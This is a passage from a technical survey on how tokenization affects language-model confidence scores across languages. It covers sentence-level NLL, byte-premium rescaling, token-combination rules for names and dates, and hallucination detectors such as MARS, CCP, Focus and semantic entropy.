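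Averaging helped only if the wording was chosen neutrally. Grouped as the translators had produced them, the German versions averaged between 6.43 and 6.64 nats per token in every group, below the English average of 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then put the most predictable German version of each sentence in one set and the least predictable in another. The first set averaged 5.89, which made German easier to predict than English, and the second averaged 7.23, which made it harder.

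This experiment doesn't directly test sentence-level NLL, because the scores Poelman and de Lhoneux tested on paraphrases were a per-token average (which they call NLL), bits per character and mean reciprocal rank. The regrouping is also an extreme case, since nobody would pick the most predictable version of each of 2,000 sentences by chance. But a translator with an unusually plain style could still shift the scores for a whole test set in one direction.

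*Apples to Apples?* repeated the test without the paraphrases, using only the two independent translations. It again built sets from the more predictable and the less predictable version of each sentence. With most vocabulary sizes, English scored above German per token on some sets and below it on others. Sentence-level NLL was lower for English than for all four German sets. Bits per byte and bits per character were also consistent, but they ranked the languages differently.

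The paper argues that paraphrases aren't a fair test because they often change the meaning slightly. "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowing the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might also be about whether there is a board or whether playing is allowed. But the paper acknowledges that including the paraphrases might have put the most predictable German set below English. Sentence-level NLL is therefore robust to ordinary differences between translations, but perhaps not to every way of wording the same content.

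Both sides agree that small samples are unreliable. In *Apples to Apples?*, the ranking of English and German was unstable with 1 to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. A model evaluation can easily use that many sentences, but a confidence monitor has to score one answer at a time. Even if sentence-level NLL is the best unit for comparing averages, it can't show whether a particular German answer is less certain than an English one or just has less common wording.

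In an earlier paper, *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025), Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux make the objection more general. They point out that someone who converts perplexity to total NLL or bits per character is still comparing different texts that a tokenizer has split in different ways.

### What removing the denominator leaves behind

The number of tokens can affect the total NLL even when nobody divides by it. How much it does so depends on how well the model has learned the language, with untrained and perfect models as the two extremes:

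| Model | NLL per token | Sentence-level NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Equal in all languages | Rises with the token count |
| Perfect | Falls as the token count rises | Unaffected by the token count |

The 50 models in *Apples to Apples?* were much closer to the second row, but they were all trained on the same amount of text. A commercial model may be close to the second row in English and closer to the first in a language that was rare in its training text.

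Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, use untrained models to show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer even within one language. They write it as a product:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \text{tokens per byte} \times \text{bits per token}$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the number of bits per token, because the model has more tokens to choose from. An untrained model with 1,024 vocabulary entries and 0.5 tokens per byte scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 bits per byte. With 65,536 entries and 0.25 tokens per byte, it scores 0.25 × 16 = 4. Neither model has learned anything, but the second scores better because its tokenizer already contains common strings. In one set of measurements, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries for English, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

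They also prove that no score can have three desirable properties at once: (1) only the true probabilities get the best score, (2) two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, and (3) all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte and total NLL have the first two properties but not the third. Subtracting the score of an untrained model with the same tokenizer would add the third property, but then two models that give every text the same probability could get different scores.

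Their analysis of multiple-choice questions may be more useful for confidence scores. They divide the NLL of the correct answer into three parts: the NLL of giving any of the listed options, of choosing the right one among them, and of writing it in one particular way. Accuracy depends only on the second part. They tested 49 trained models on four benchmarks, with two ways of presenting the options. In every condition, choosing the right option accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers. Most of the difference came from giving any of the listed options.

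This suggests that, for tasks with a fixed list of answers, the total probability of those answers is a better denominator. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.10 in one language, and their translations 0.06 and 0.02 in another, with the remaining probability going to other wordings. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for both answers gives 0.75 in each language. This works as long as tokenization lowers the probabilities of both answers by the same factor. If the word for "no" in the second language takes an extra token that halves its probability to 0.01, the confidence in "yes" rises to 0.86.

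### Using parallel text to correct single answers

Free answers have no such list and rarely have a parallel version. Translating each question and answer into English and scoring the English answer adds translation errors. It also fails to measure the model's confidence in the original language, since a model may know a fact in English but not in Yoruba.

A parallel test set can still provide an average correction for each language. Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024, compares the total NLL of a set of English texts with that of their translations into language $L$:

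$$\mathrm{IP}_L = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}_{\mathrm{English}}}{\mathrm{NLL}_L}$$

A value of 1 means the two totals are equal, and a lower value means the model predicts the other language less well. GPT-2's value for Russian is 99.34/248.56, or 0.40. Information parity also depends on how well the model predicts English. If further training makes the model worse at English, raising the English total from 20 to 25 nats, and leaves the other language at 40, information parity rises from 0.50 to 0.63 without improvement in the other language. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025), a study of adapting models to new languages, avoids this by taking the English total from one fixed model.

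Multiplying each answer's NLL by the information parity of its language would equalize the averages on the test set. But part of a higher NLL may come from gaps in what the model learned, which a confidence score should reflect. *Apples to Apples?* kept every difference in prediction, which was right for measuring how well models predict text, but a monitor should keep only the differences that help identify wrong answers. Parallel text alone can't separate those from the rest. The ratio may also not hold for the model's own answers, which usually have much higher probabilities than translated news.

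### Rescaling bytes

A more limited correction adjusts only for how many bytes a language needs. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured the number of bytes that a text takes in each of 1,155 languages relative to English, which they call the byte premium. It is 1.05 for German, 1.47 for Arabic, 1.82 for Russian, 2.37 for Hindi and 5.10 for Burmese. Multiplying bits per byte by this ratio, $r_L$, gives the bits per English-equivalent byte:

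$$\text{rescaled score} = r_L \times \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{B \ln 2}$$

Here $B$ is the number of bytes in the answer. In the example of the two translations, the ratio is 100/40 = 2.5, and 2.5 × 0.29 gives 0.72 bits, the same as for the first translation. The ratio doesn't depend on a tokenizer, so it remains valid when the operator changes models.

The ratios are fairly easy to obtain. Arnett and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between ratios from three large collections of parallel text. Ratios from only 100 lines per language pair had a correlation of 0.955 with those from the full data. For a language with no parallel text, they predict the ratio from features such as its script and the variety of its characters. The typical error was 0.26 for common scripts and 0.59 for rare ones. If the true ratio is 2.5, an error of 0.59 changes every score by about 24%. Measured ratios may also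 be wrong. The published ratio is 1.97 for Irish but 0.99 for the closely related Scottish Gaelic, and this gap probably reflects a problem in the parallel text rather than a difference between the languages.

This method assumes that each answer has the typical byte ratio of its language, but short answers often don't. Suppose the answer to a question is "1947", with an NLL of 0.5 nats in both English and Hindi. If the Hindi answer uses the same digits, both answers have four bytes and score 0.18 bits per byte. Rescaling raises the Hindi score to 0.43, which creates a false gap. English names, program code and product numbers cause the same problem, so an operator should apply the ratio only to the part of the answer written in the language's own script.

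Rescaling also still divides by length, so within a language it keeps the bias towards long answers.

### Ranking answers within a language

The other substitute avoids comparing raw scores between languages. The operator collects a reference sample of answers in each language and replaces each new score with its position in that sample:

1. Save the scores of several hundred typical answers in each language, with separate samples for different scripts.
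2. For each new answer, find the share of saved answers in the same language that were less certain.
3. Use that share as the score. A value of 0.9 means that 90% of the reference answers were less certain.

Ranks within a language don't change if tokenization multiplies all the scores in that language by the same number or adds the same amount to each, so byte ratios and information parity are unnecessary. The choice between summing and averaging still matters, because it changes the order within a language.

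Ranking scores within each language hides differences in accuracy between languages, as does fitting a separate line to each language. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time in English and 60% in Yoruba. If a system accepted the top 80% of answers in each language, the selective error would be 25% in Yoruba and zero in English, even with a score that separated right from wrong answers perfectly. Graded answers in each language are the remedy for this problem too.

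Ranks are also comparable only if users ask equally hard questions in each language. If English speakers mostly ask about opening hours and Hindi speakers mostly ask about contracts, a rank of 0.8 means something different in each group. Separate samples for each subject would help, but they would be smaller. With 50 reference answers, the 95% margin of error around a rank of 0.8 is about 0.11, compared with 0.025 for 1,000 answers.

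The reference sample should stay fixed while the system is running. If the operator keeps replacing it with recent answers, a fifth of them will always rank in the bottom fifth, even after an update that makes the model worse in that language. With a fixed sample, more answers would rank low after a drop in confidence. A new model or tokenizer requires a new sample, and the operator should grade some of its answers before relying on the ranks.

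## Scoring names, numbers and technical terms that span several tokens

An answer is often right or wrong because of a single name, date or dose, so a monitor may need to score those words alone. When names span several tokens, the rule for combining the token probabilities can determine which of two names looks more certain.

### Where the uncertainty sits

Once a model has written "Shake" in answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?", the next token, "speare", is almost certain. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why the second token's probability is nearly uninformative. The first token's probability reflects the uncertainty about the author, because that is where "Shakespeare" diverges from other possible names.

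*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger tests. In Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, entropy was highest at the first token and then dropped sharply. The first token's entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 models, first-token entropy had AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.85 on English questions.

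They also gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it write the rest. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer openings combined. Some of these corrections may be lucky guesses, because an opening such as "P" makes "Paris" easier to guess.

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examines passages in longer text that annotators marked as hallucinated, meaning false or unsupported. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from tokens in sound text with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage had six to eight tokens, so averaging entropy over the passage would dilute the signal from the first token. The first token's advantage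 also varied widely between responses.

### Five rules for one drug name and one date

Suppose a tokenizer splits the invented drug name "Zelcorvant" into "Z", "el", "cor" and "vant", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. It splits the date "3 May 1987" into "3", "May", "198" and "7", with probabilities of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.75. For the weighted mean, the drug name's first token gets a weight of 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each. The day, month and year get a weight of one third each, with the year's weight split equally between its two tokens.

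| Rule | Drug name | Date | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.80 | Date |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.75 | Date |
| Product (summed NLL) | 0.58 | 0.46 | Drug name |
| Geometric mean (NLL per token) | 0.87 | 0.82 | Drug name |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.82 | Date |

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the product is the chance that this exact text is correct. The date has the lower product because all four of its tokens are uncertain. The minimum and the first token's probability don't reflect that. The geometric mean ranks the two in the same order as the product, but it raises both scores above 0.8. If only the year matters, the score should cover only "198" and "7", which gives 0.675.

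The minimum token probability also has a length bias, because each additional token is another chance of a low value. If each token of a correct name independently has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, the minimum flags 5% of correct one-token names and 26% of correct six-token names.

The first-token rule fails when two candidates begin with the same token. Suppose there is also a drug called "Zelcortide", and the model gives "Z", "el", "cor" and "vant" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.52. The first token's score is 0.99, although the model gives the two drugs almost equal probability. The minimum (0.52) and the product (0.50) reflect this uncertainty, but the geometric mean is still 0.84. Real drug names can also start with the same letters, as the antibiotics cefazolin and ceftriaxone do.

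A wrong number often begins with the same tokens as the right one. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written "$1," and assigns a high probability to both "699" and "499". *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), the group's earlier paper on a benchmark for detecting false claims, points out that calling the dollar sign and the comma wrong would be arbitrary, since both could appear in the right price. Similarly, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) notes that only the final "02" may be wrong in "born in 2002".

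The first-token rule may also mislead when comparing scripts. Sok and colleagues found that in non-Latin scripts the first token of an answer is usually a single character. Its probability covers every candidate that starts with that character. If a model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three Russian names with the same initial letter, the first token scores 0.9, and the uncertainty between the names appears only in later tokens. A tokenizer that keeps the opening syllables together would show that uncertainty at the first token.

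### Tests of the simple rules

The clearest comparison of ways to score single words comes from speech recognition. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) built a system that transcribes lectures with OpenAI's Whisper model and marks doubtful words. Whisper can split a word into several tokens. For example, it splits the Russian word for "networks" into its first letter and the remaining three. To score a word, the researchers tried the minimum, the sum and the mean of its tokens' log-probabilities. The minimum and the sum performed about equally well, and both did better than the mean, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

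Bondarenko and colleagues then tested the word scores on seven Russian recordings of 20 to 40 minutes each. Marking about 5% of the words as uncertain caught 35% of the errors, not counting words Whisper had left out. Each word's score covers only one way of writing it. Whisper may divide the probability of a spoken "cat" among "cat", "Cat" and the split "C" plus "at", and the researchers left adding up these probabilities to later work.

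Rules that don't average away a single uncertain token have also worked better in studies of claims, which usually contain several words. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) found in preliminary tests that the highest token entropy in a claim worked noticeably better than the average or the lowest. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan and colleagues compared the mean, maximum, geometric mean and product of the token scores on 9,359 claims in English, French, German and Spanish. The product was best for every uncertainty method they tried.

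The product did better than the maximum on claims, but in a word-level test the minimum and the sum did about equally well. This difference is plausible because a claim can be wrong in several places, while a word of two tokens usually involves one real choice. But part of the product's advantage may come from longer claims being wrong more often, as with long mathematical solutions.

### Weighting tokens by their importance

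Most tokens in a sentence have little to do with whether its main fact is right. In "Mars is known as the Red Planet", given as the answer to a question about which planet has that name, only "Mars" answers the question. Meaning-Aware Response Scoring (MARS), the method that Bakman and colleagues propose, therefore raises each token's probability to a power that reflects its importance:

$$\mathrm{MARS} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)^{w_l}, \qquad w_l = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_l}{2}$$

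The importances $u_l$ in an answer add up to 1. The method sets them by removing one phrase at a time and using a neural network to check whether the shortened answer still matches the original. Phrases whose removal changes the answer most get the most importance. The method then divides each phrase's importance equally among its tokens. In practice, a small model with 110 million parameters estimates the phrases and their importances in one pass.

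Working with phrases keeps "William" and "Shakespeare" together, but the score still depends on the tokenizer. Suppose the answer is "Shakespeare wrote it", all the importance belongs to the name, and the probabilities are 0.5 for "Shake", 0.99 for "speare" and 0.9 for each of the other two words.

| Treatment of the name | MARS score |
|---|---|
| One token with probability 0.495 | 0.60 |
| Two tokens with equal shares | 0.75 |
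| Two tokens, all importance on the less certain one | 0.63 |
| Two tokens, all importance on the more certain one | 0.89 |

Splitting the name raises the score from 0.60 to 0.75 even though the probability of the whole answer does not change. Putting all the importance on the less certain token removes nearly all of this increase.

Bakman and colleagues tested these options on trivia questions. With Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.702 for the ordinary length-normalized score, 0.751 for both equal shares and the less certain token, and 0.699 for the more certain token. Weighting separate tokens instead of phrases gave 0.725. Equal shares ranked answers as well as the less certain token did, but a threshold could still affect split and unsplit names differently.

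*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR, 2023) multiplies each token's uncertainty by its relevance, which is high if removing the token changes the meaning of the sentence a lot. This can fail for a name split into several tokens. If removing any one of them barely changes the meaning, they all get low weights, and so does the name as a whole.

Focus, another method from 2023, combines several adjustments:

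1. It keeps only keywords, such as names and nouns, and sets the score of every other token to zero.
2. It adjusts the token probabilities for how rare each token is in a large collection of documents.
3. It adds the NLL to a measure of how many tokens the model was choosing among.
4. It adds 0.9 times the average score of the earlier tokens, weighted by how much attention the model paid to each of them.

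The keyword filter works on words, but the rest of the calculation works on tokens, so a common fragment inside a rare name may count as common text. The fourth step partly offsets the dilution of long names, because even a nearly certain last piece inherits uncertainty from the first. If the first piece scores 2 and receives half of the last piece's attention, and the other half goes to tokens that score zero, the last piece inherits 0.9. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their tests because fast modern implementations don't provide the attention weights.

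The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a score of this type whose last step is averaging over all the tokens in the response. A name contributes six terms to that average if it is split into six tokens, but only one if it is a single token.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced, instead changes which alternatives count as uncertainty. A model may be unsure which fact to mention next, how to word it, or which fact is true. Only the last of these matters for fact-checking. A separate model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another sorts the alternatives to each word:

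$$\mathrm{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

Suppose a biography reads "She studied painting", and the model gave "painting" a probability of 0.3, "art" 0.1, "sculpture" 0.2 and "in" 0.4. CCP leaves out "in" because it would begin a different fact. If the separate model accepts "art" as having the same meaning as "painting", CCP is (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.67.

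Fadeeva and colleagues' original method scores whole words. When a word spans several tokens, the method generates complete alternative words before comparing them. It gives function words such as "the" a score of 1 and multiplies the scores of the words in a claim. Splitting a word therefore matters less than in the other methods, though it can still affect the probabilities. The method performed better than simpler scores on biographies in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

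Dentan and colleagues replace the sentence-comparison model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Their method treats tokens that tend to have the same neighbours, such as "699" and "499", as competing facts, but not "an" and "the", whose neighbours differ. If one token is the beginning of another, the method doesn't count them as contradictory, because the language model can write the rest in the next step. This avoids some false alarms from different splits of the same word. Among the most suspicious claims, the new method had an average precision of 78%, compared with 69% for CCP, although CCP had the higher overall AUROC.

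### HalluEntity

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested these scores on HalluEntity, their dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 entities, 15% of which are hallucinated. For example, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right but the town is wrong. They computed token scores with 17 open models and averaged them over each entity. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that were hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated entities that were flagged. Both are measured at the threshold that best balances them.

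| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (NLL) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

CCP's best threshold flagged every entity. If 150 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, Focus would flag about 257, 99 of them correctly. The choice of score affected AUROC more than the choice of model did. Across all 17 models, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus.

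Some of Focus's lead probably comes from its keyword filter. The dataset's "entities" include punctuation and words such as "he" and "on", which are labeled correct. About 36% of the numbers and 31% of the proper nouns were in hallucinated entities, compared with 12% of the prepositions. A score that marked every name and number as doubtful would therefore beat guessing without distinguishing true names from false ones. Focus tended to do this, highlighting "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" even where they were accurate.

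SAR made the opposite error and missed many false names. Yeh and colleagues give the example of "Santa Cruz", where removing either word barely changes the sentence's similarity to the original. The same should happen when a tokenizer splits a single word, but they didn't test this separately.

Position in the sentence also made the likelihood score less reliable. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were in hallucinated entities, compared with 36% of the last six. But the models were less certain at the start, so the score produced more false alarms there and missed more errors at the end. A name can therefore look less certain early in a sentence than later, regardless of how many tokens it spans.

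HalluEntity doesn't show whether averaging was a good choice, because Yeh and colleagues used it for every score. Averaging may have hurt CCP in particular, since the original method multiplies word scores, while HalluEntity averaged token scores. But the benchmark that Dentan and colleagues used also stores token probabilities, and CCP did well there. CCP may also have done worse in HalluEntity because the 17 models were scoring ChatGPT's text instead of their own. A low probability can then mean that Llama would have generated a different fact or wording, which is weak evidence of how certain ChatGPT was.

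### Medical and legal text

Obeso and colleagues had each model score its own text and took the highest uncertainty of any token in an entity. They tested short trivia answers, long answers on general topics (LongFact) and long medical answers (HealthBench). These are the AUROCs for two Llama models:

| Test | Perplexity, 8B | Entropy, 8B | Perplexity, 70B | Entropy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
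| LongFact | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Token probabilities worked worst on medical text. A perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound entities caught only 20% of the hallucinated ones for the smaller model and 24% for the larger. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did much better, with AUROCs of at least 0.86 on the same text.

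Weighting tokens helped little in a separate medical test. Bakman and colleagues collected 415 medical questions with objective answers, and MARS raised the AUROC of the length-normalized score from 0.624 to 0.629. They suggest that medical answers are harder to score because they need several sentences of explanation, while trivia answers usually take one sentence.

Neither result shows that splitting drug names is the cause. The medical answers also differ from trivia in length and subject, and the labels for HealthBench contain errors. Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label the entities, and a human who checked 50 entities from their data agreed with 84% of the model's labels. A test that isolates the effect of splitting would have to compare drug names with different numbers of tokens in otherwise similar sentences.

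In legal text, it can be unclear which words to score. One generated case summary in the same study fabricated the detail "at his residence in San Diego". San Diego is a real city, but the summary wrongly connected it with the defendant. A monitor that scores only names and dates could miss the words where the false connection begins.

A single digit in a chemical name can distinguish two substances. For example, the names 1,1-dichloroethane and 1,2-dichloroethane differ only in the second number. The minimum or product of the token probabilities is therefore a better starting point for scoring chemical names than an average.

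### Dates and names across languages

Token boundaries don't always match the parts of a date. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of "20250312", which one tokenizer splits into "202", "503" and "12". The middle token contains the last digit of the year and both digits of the month. No combination of these token scores gives the model's confidence in the year alone. Asking the model to write dates with hyphens should help, because the year, month and day then usually get separate tokens.

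Splitting dates may also make the answers less accurate. Bhatia and colleagues found that heavy splitting was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between splitting and accuracy on date arithmetic was -0.97 in Hausa and -0.89 in Arabic, but only -0.17 in English. If splitting causes some of these errors, a confidence score should be lower for heavily split dates in Hausa. But the correlation could also arise because the models that split Hausa dates most have learned less Hausa.

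Names from another script add uncertainty about spelling. A model writing in Russian may give a probability of 0.45 to a company's name in Latin letters and 0.45 to the same name in Cyrillic. The first token then scores 0.45, although the company's total probability is 0.90. One of Bondarenko and colleagues' methods looks for disagreements between two speech recognizers, but ignores a difference if one version is in Latin letters and the other in Cyrillic, since both are probably valid. A confidence score can similarly add up the probabilities of known spellings. CCP does this automatically if its comparison model treats the spellings as the same name, but Dentan and colleagues warn that these models are trained on English and work less well in other languages.

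### Rare names are split more and known less

Rare names usually take more tokens. They also appear less often in a language model's training data, so the model is more likely to get facts about them wrong. A low score for a six-token name could come from the split into tokens, from the shortage of training data about the name, or from both. HalluEntity, the MARS experiments and the speech-recognition test don't separate these causes, because none compares equally common names with different numbers of tokens. The experiment by Lesci and colleagues isolated the effect of a split on a word's probability, but it didn't measure whether answers were right.

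Whether to use the product or the geometric mean of the token probabilities depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that rare names take five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, so the product is 0.59 and the geometric mean is 0.90. If the model gets 59% of such names right, the product is well calibrated and the geometric mean is too high. If it gets 90% right, the product is too low because it falls with each extra token.

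An operator can check this without knowing the cause. They can grade a few hundred answers, group them by the number of tokens in the name, and compare each rule's average score with the accuracy in each group. The result holds only for that model and tokenizer.

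## Using scores based on meaning, repeated sampling or internal states

The product and the geometric mean of the token probabilities score only the string the model wrote. A monitor can instead sample several answers and compare their meanings, train a classifier on the network's internal states, or ask the model to state its confidence. These methods depend less on how many tokens an answer has, but most need extra computation or deeper access to the model.

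### How wordings share an answer's probability

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the two strings that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second string were "Rome". The entropy over the two meanings is 0.33.

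Different spellings of a name divide its probability in the same way. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) give the example of Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which Llama 70B named correctly in Bengali but spelled slightly differently from the reference answer. Summing probabilities over the ways to split a text into tokens doesn't combine the spellings, because each one is a different text.

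### Calculating semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings. The method of Kuhn and colleagues has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They found that fewer than 20 are often enough.
2. Use a smaller model to check whether two answers entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is. Put the answers in the same group only if this holds in both directions.
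3. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each group $c$.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Checking whether each answer implies the other keeps "Paris" in a separate group from "a city in France", which follows from "Paris" but doesn't imply it. The smaller model reads each answer together with the question because "Paris" alone isn't a statement. It needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each group, since a group's members all have the same meaning.

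Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the method to find confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that confabulates a date is likely to give a different date in the next sample. If a model has learned a wrong date and repeats it every time, all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero.

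Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than a particular answer. If 80% of the sampled answers are Paris and 20% are Lyon, the entropy is the same whichever answer the user receives. Self-consistency, a simpler score, is the share of samples that match the answer the system gave, so it would be 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon.

### Raw probabilities, geometric means or counts

Researchers use the name "semantic entropy" for methods that weigh sampled answers in different ways. Suppose a model produces three answers, A1, A2 and B, where A1 and A2 have the same meaning and so form one group, while B forms another. Researchers divide the group weights by their total before calculating the entropy, because the samples don't cover every possible string.

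| | Tokens | Raw probability | Geometric mean | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1 |
| A2 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Share of meaning A | | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy (nats) | | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The geometric mean gives A2 more weight than A1, although A2 is only one-sixth as likely. If another tokenizer split B into nine tokens but left its total probability at 0.10, B's geometric mean would rise to 0.77 and the length-normalized entropy would rise from 0.60 to 0.67. Splitting A1 into nine tokens instead would lower the length-normalized entropy to 0.55. The versions based on raw probabilities and counts wouldn't change in either case.

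Kuhn and colleagues warn that dividing by length isn't always justified, but researchers still use the length-normalized version of semantic entropy. Datta and colleagues calculated it in their multilingual tests. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) also calculated it in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, where they treat semantic entropy as a measure of how varied a model's ideas are.

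Raw probabilities can cause a different problem. Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging over the groups they find, without dividing by the total:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of groups. In the example, the estimate is 1.68. If tokenization halved the probability of every answer in some language, the estimate would rise by log 2, to 2.37, while the entropy in the table would stay at 0.53. Dividing by the total is therefore safer for comparing languages.

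When software sums the raw probabilities of sampled answers, it should add each distinct string only once. If "Paris" appears in 15 of 20 samples, its probability already reflects how often the model produces it, so adding that probability 15 times counts the frequency twice. If the software uses sample counts instead, it should include all 15.

### What counting leaves uncorrected

The count version needs no token probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text. But the tokenizer can still affect which answers the model writes. If splitting a name lowers its probability, as Lesci and colleagues found, the name will appear in fewer samples.

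The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, can make token count matter in another way. At temperature 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the likelier tokens at each position separately. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 and there is one alternative at each position. At temperature 0.5, the answer appears in 94% of samples if it is a single token, but in 99% if it consists of four equally likely tokens. At temperature 1, it appears in 80% of samples either way, so temperature 1 is better for estimating confidence.

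Small samples are another source of error. With 20 samples, an agreement rate of 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.18, and a meaning with a probability of 5% won't appear in 36% of sets of that size. Datta and colleagues found that AUROC for semantic entropy hardly changed between 10 and 20 samples, but AUROC measures average ranking, which is less sensitive to this noise than a fixed threshold.

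The result also depends on the model that groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of one such model's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were correct on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given text. Tan and colleagues tested six grouping models on 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems. The models' accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%, and two of them scored 52.7%, the same as answering "no" every time.

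Both tests were in English, and a grouping model may be weaker in other languages. If 20 Hindi answers have the same meaning but the grouping model splits them into two equal groups, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.69. If it merges different names into one group, the entropy is too low. The count version can therefore produce a gap between languages even when token counts have no effect.

### Tests in five languages

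Datta and colleagues tested Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models had to name the capital, country or official language of a place, or answer multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities (not available in Urdu). To compute semantic entropy, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and used the multilingual model LaBSE to convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They grouped together answers with a similarity above 0.75, a threshold that native speakers helped to choose.

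They compared this with SelfCheckGPT, which measures how well the wording of an answer matches that of other samples, and with classifiers trained on the model's internal states. These states, also called hidden states, are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The table gives averages over the four models, with accuracy in percent and AUROC for the two scores:

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
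|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capitals** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Classifier | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| **Official languages** | | | | | |
| Accuracy | 81% | 74% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Classifier | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| **Science** | | | | | |
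| Accuracy | 61% | 54% | 42% | 42% | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 | |
| Classifier | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | |

From English to Urdu, accuracy on capitals fell by 51 percentage points, while AUROC fell by 12 points for semantic entropy and 9 for the classifier. Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors' performance falls much less than the models' accuracy, often several times less.

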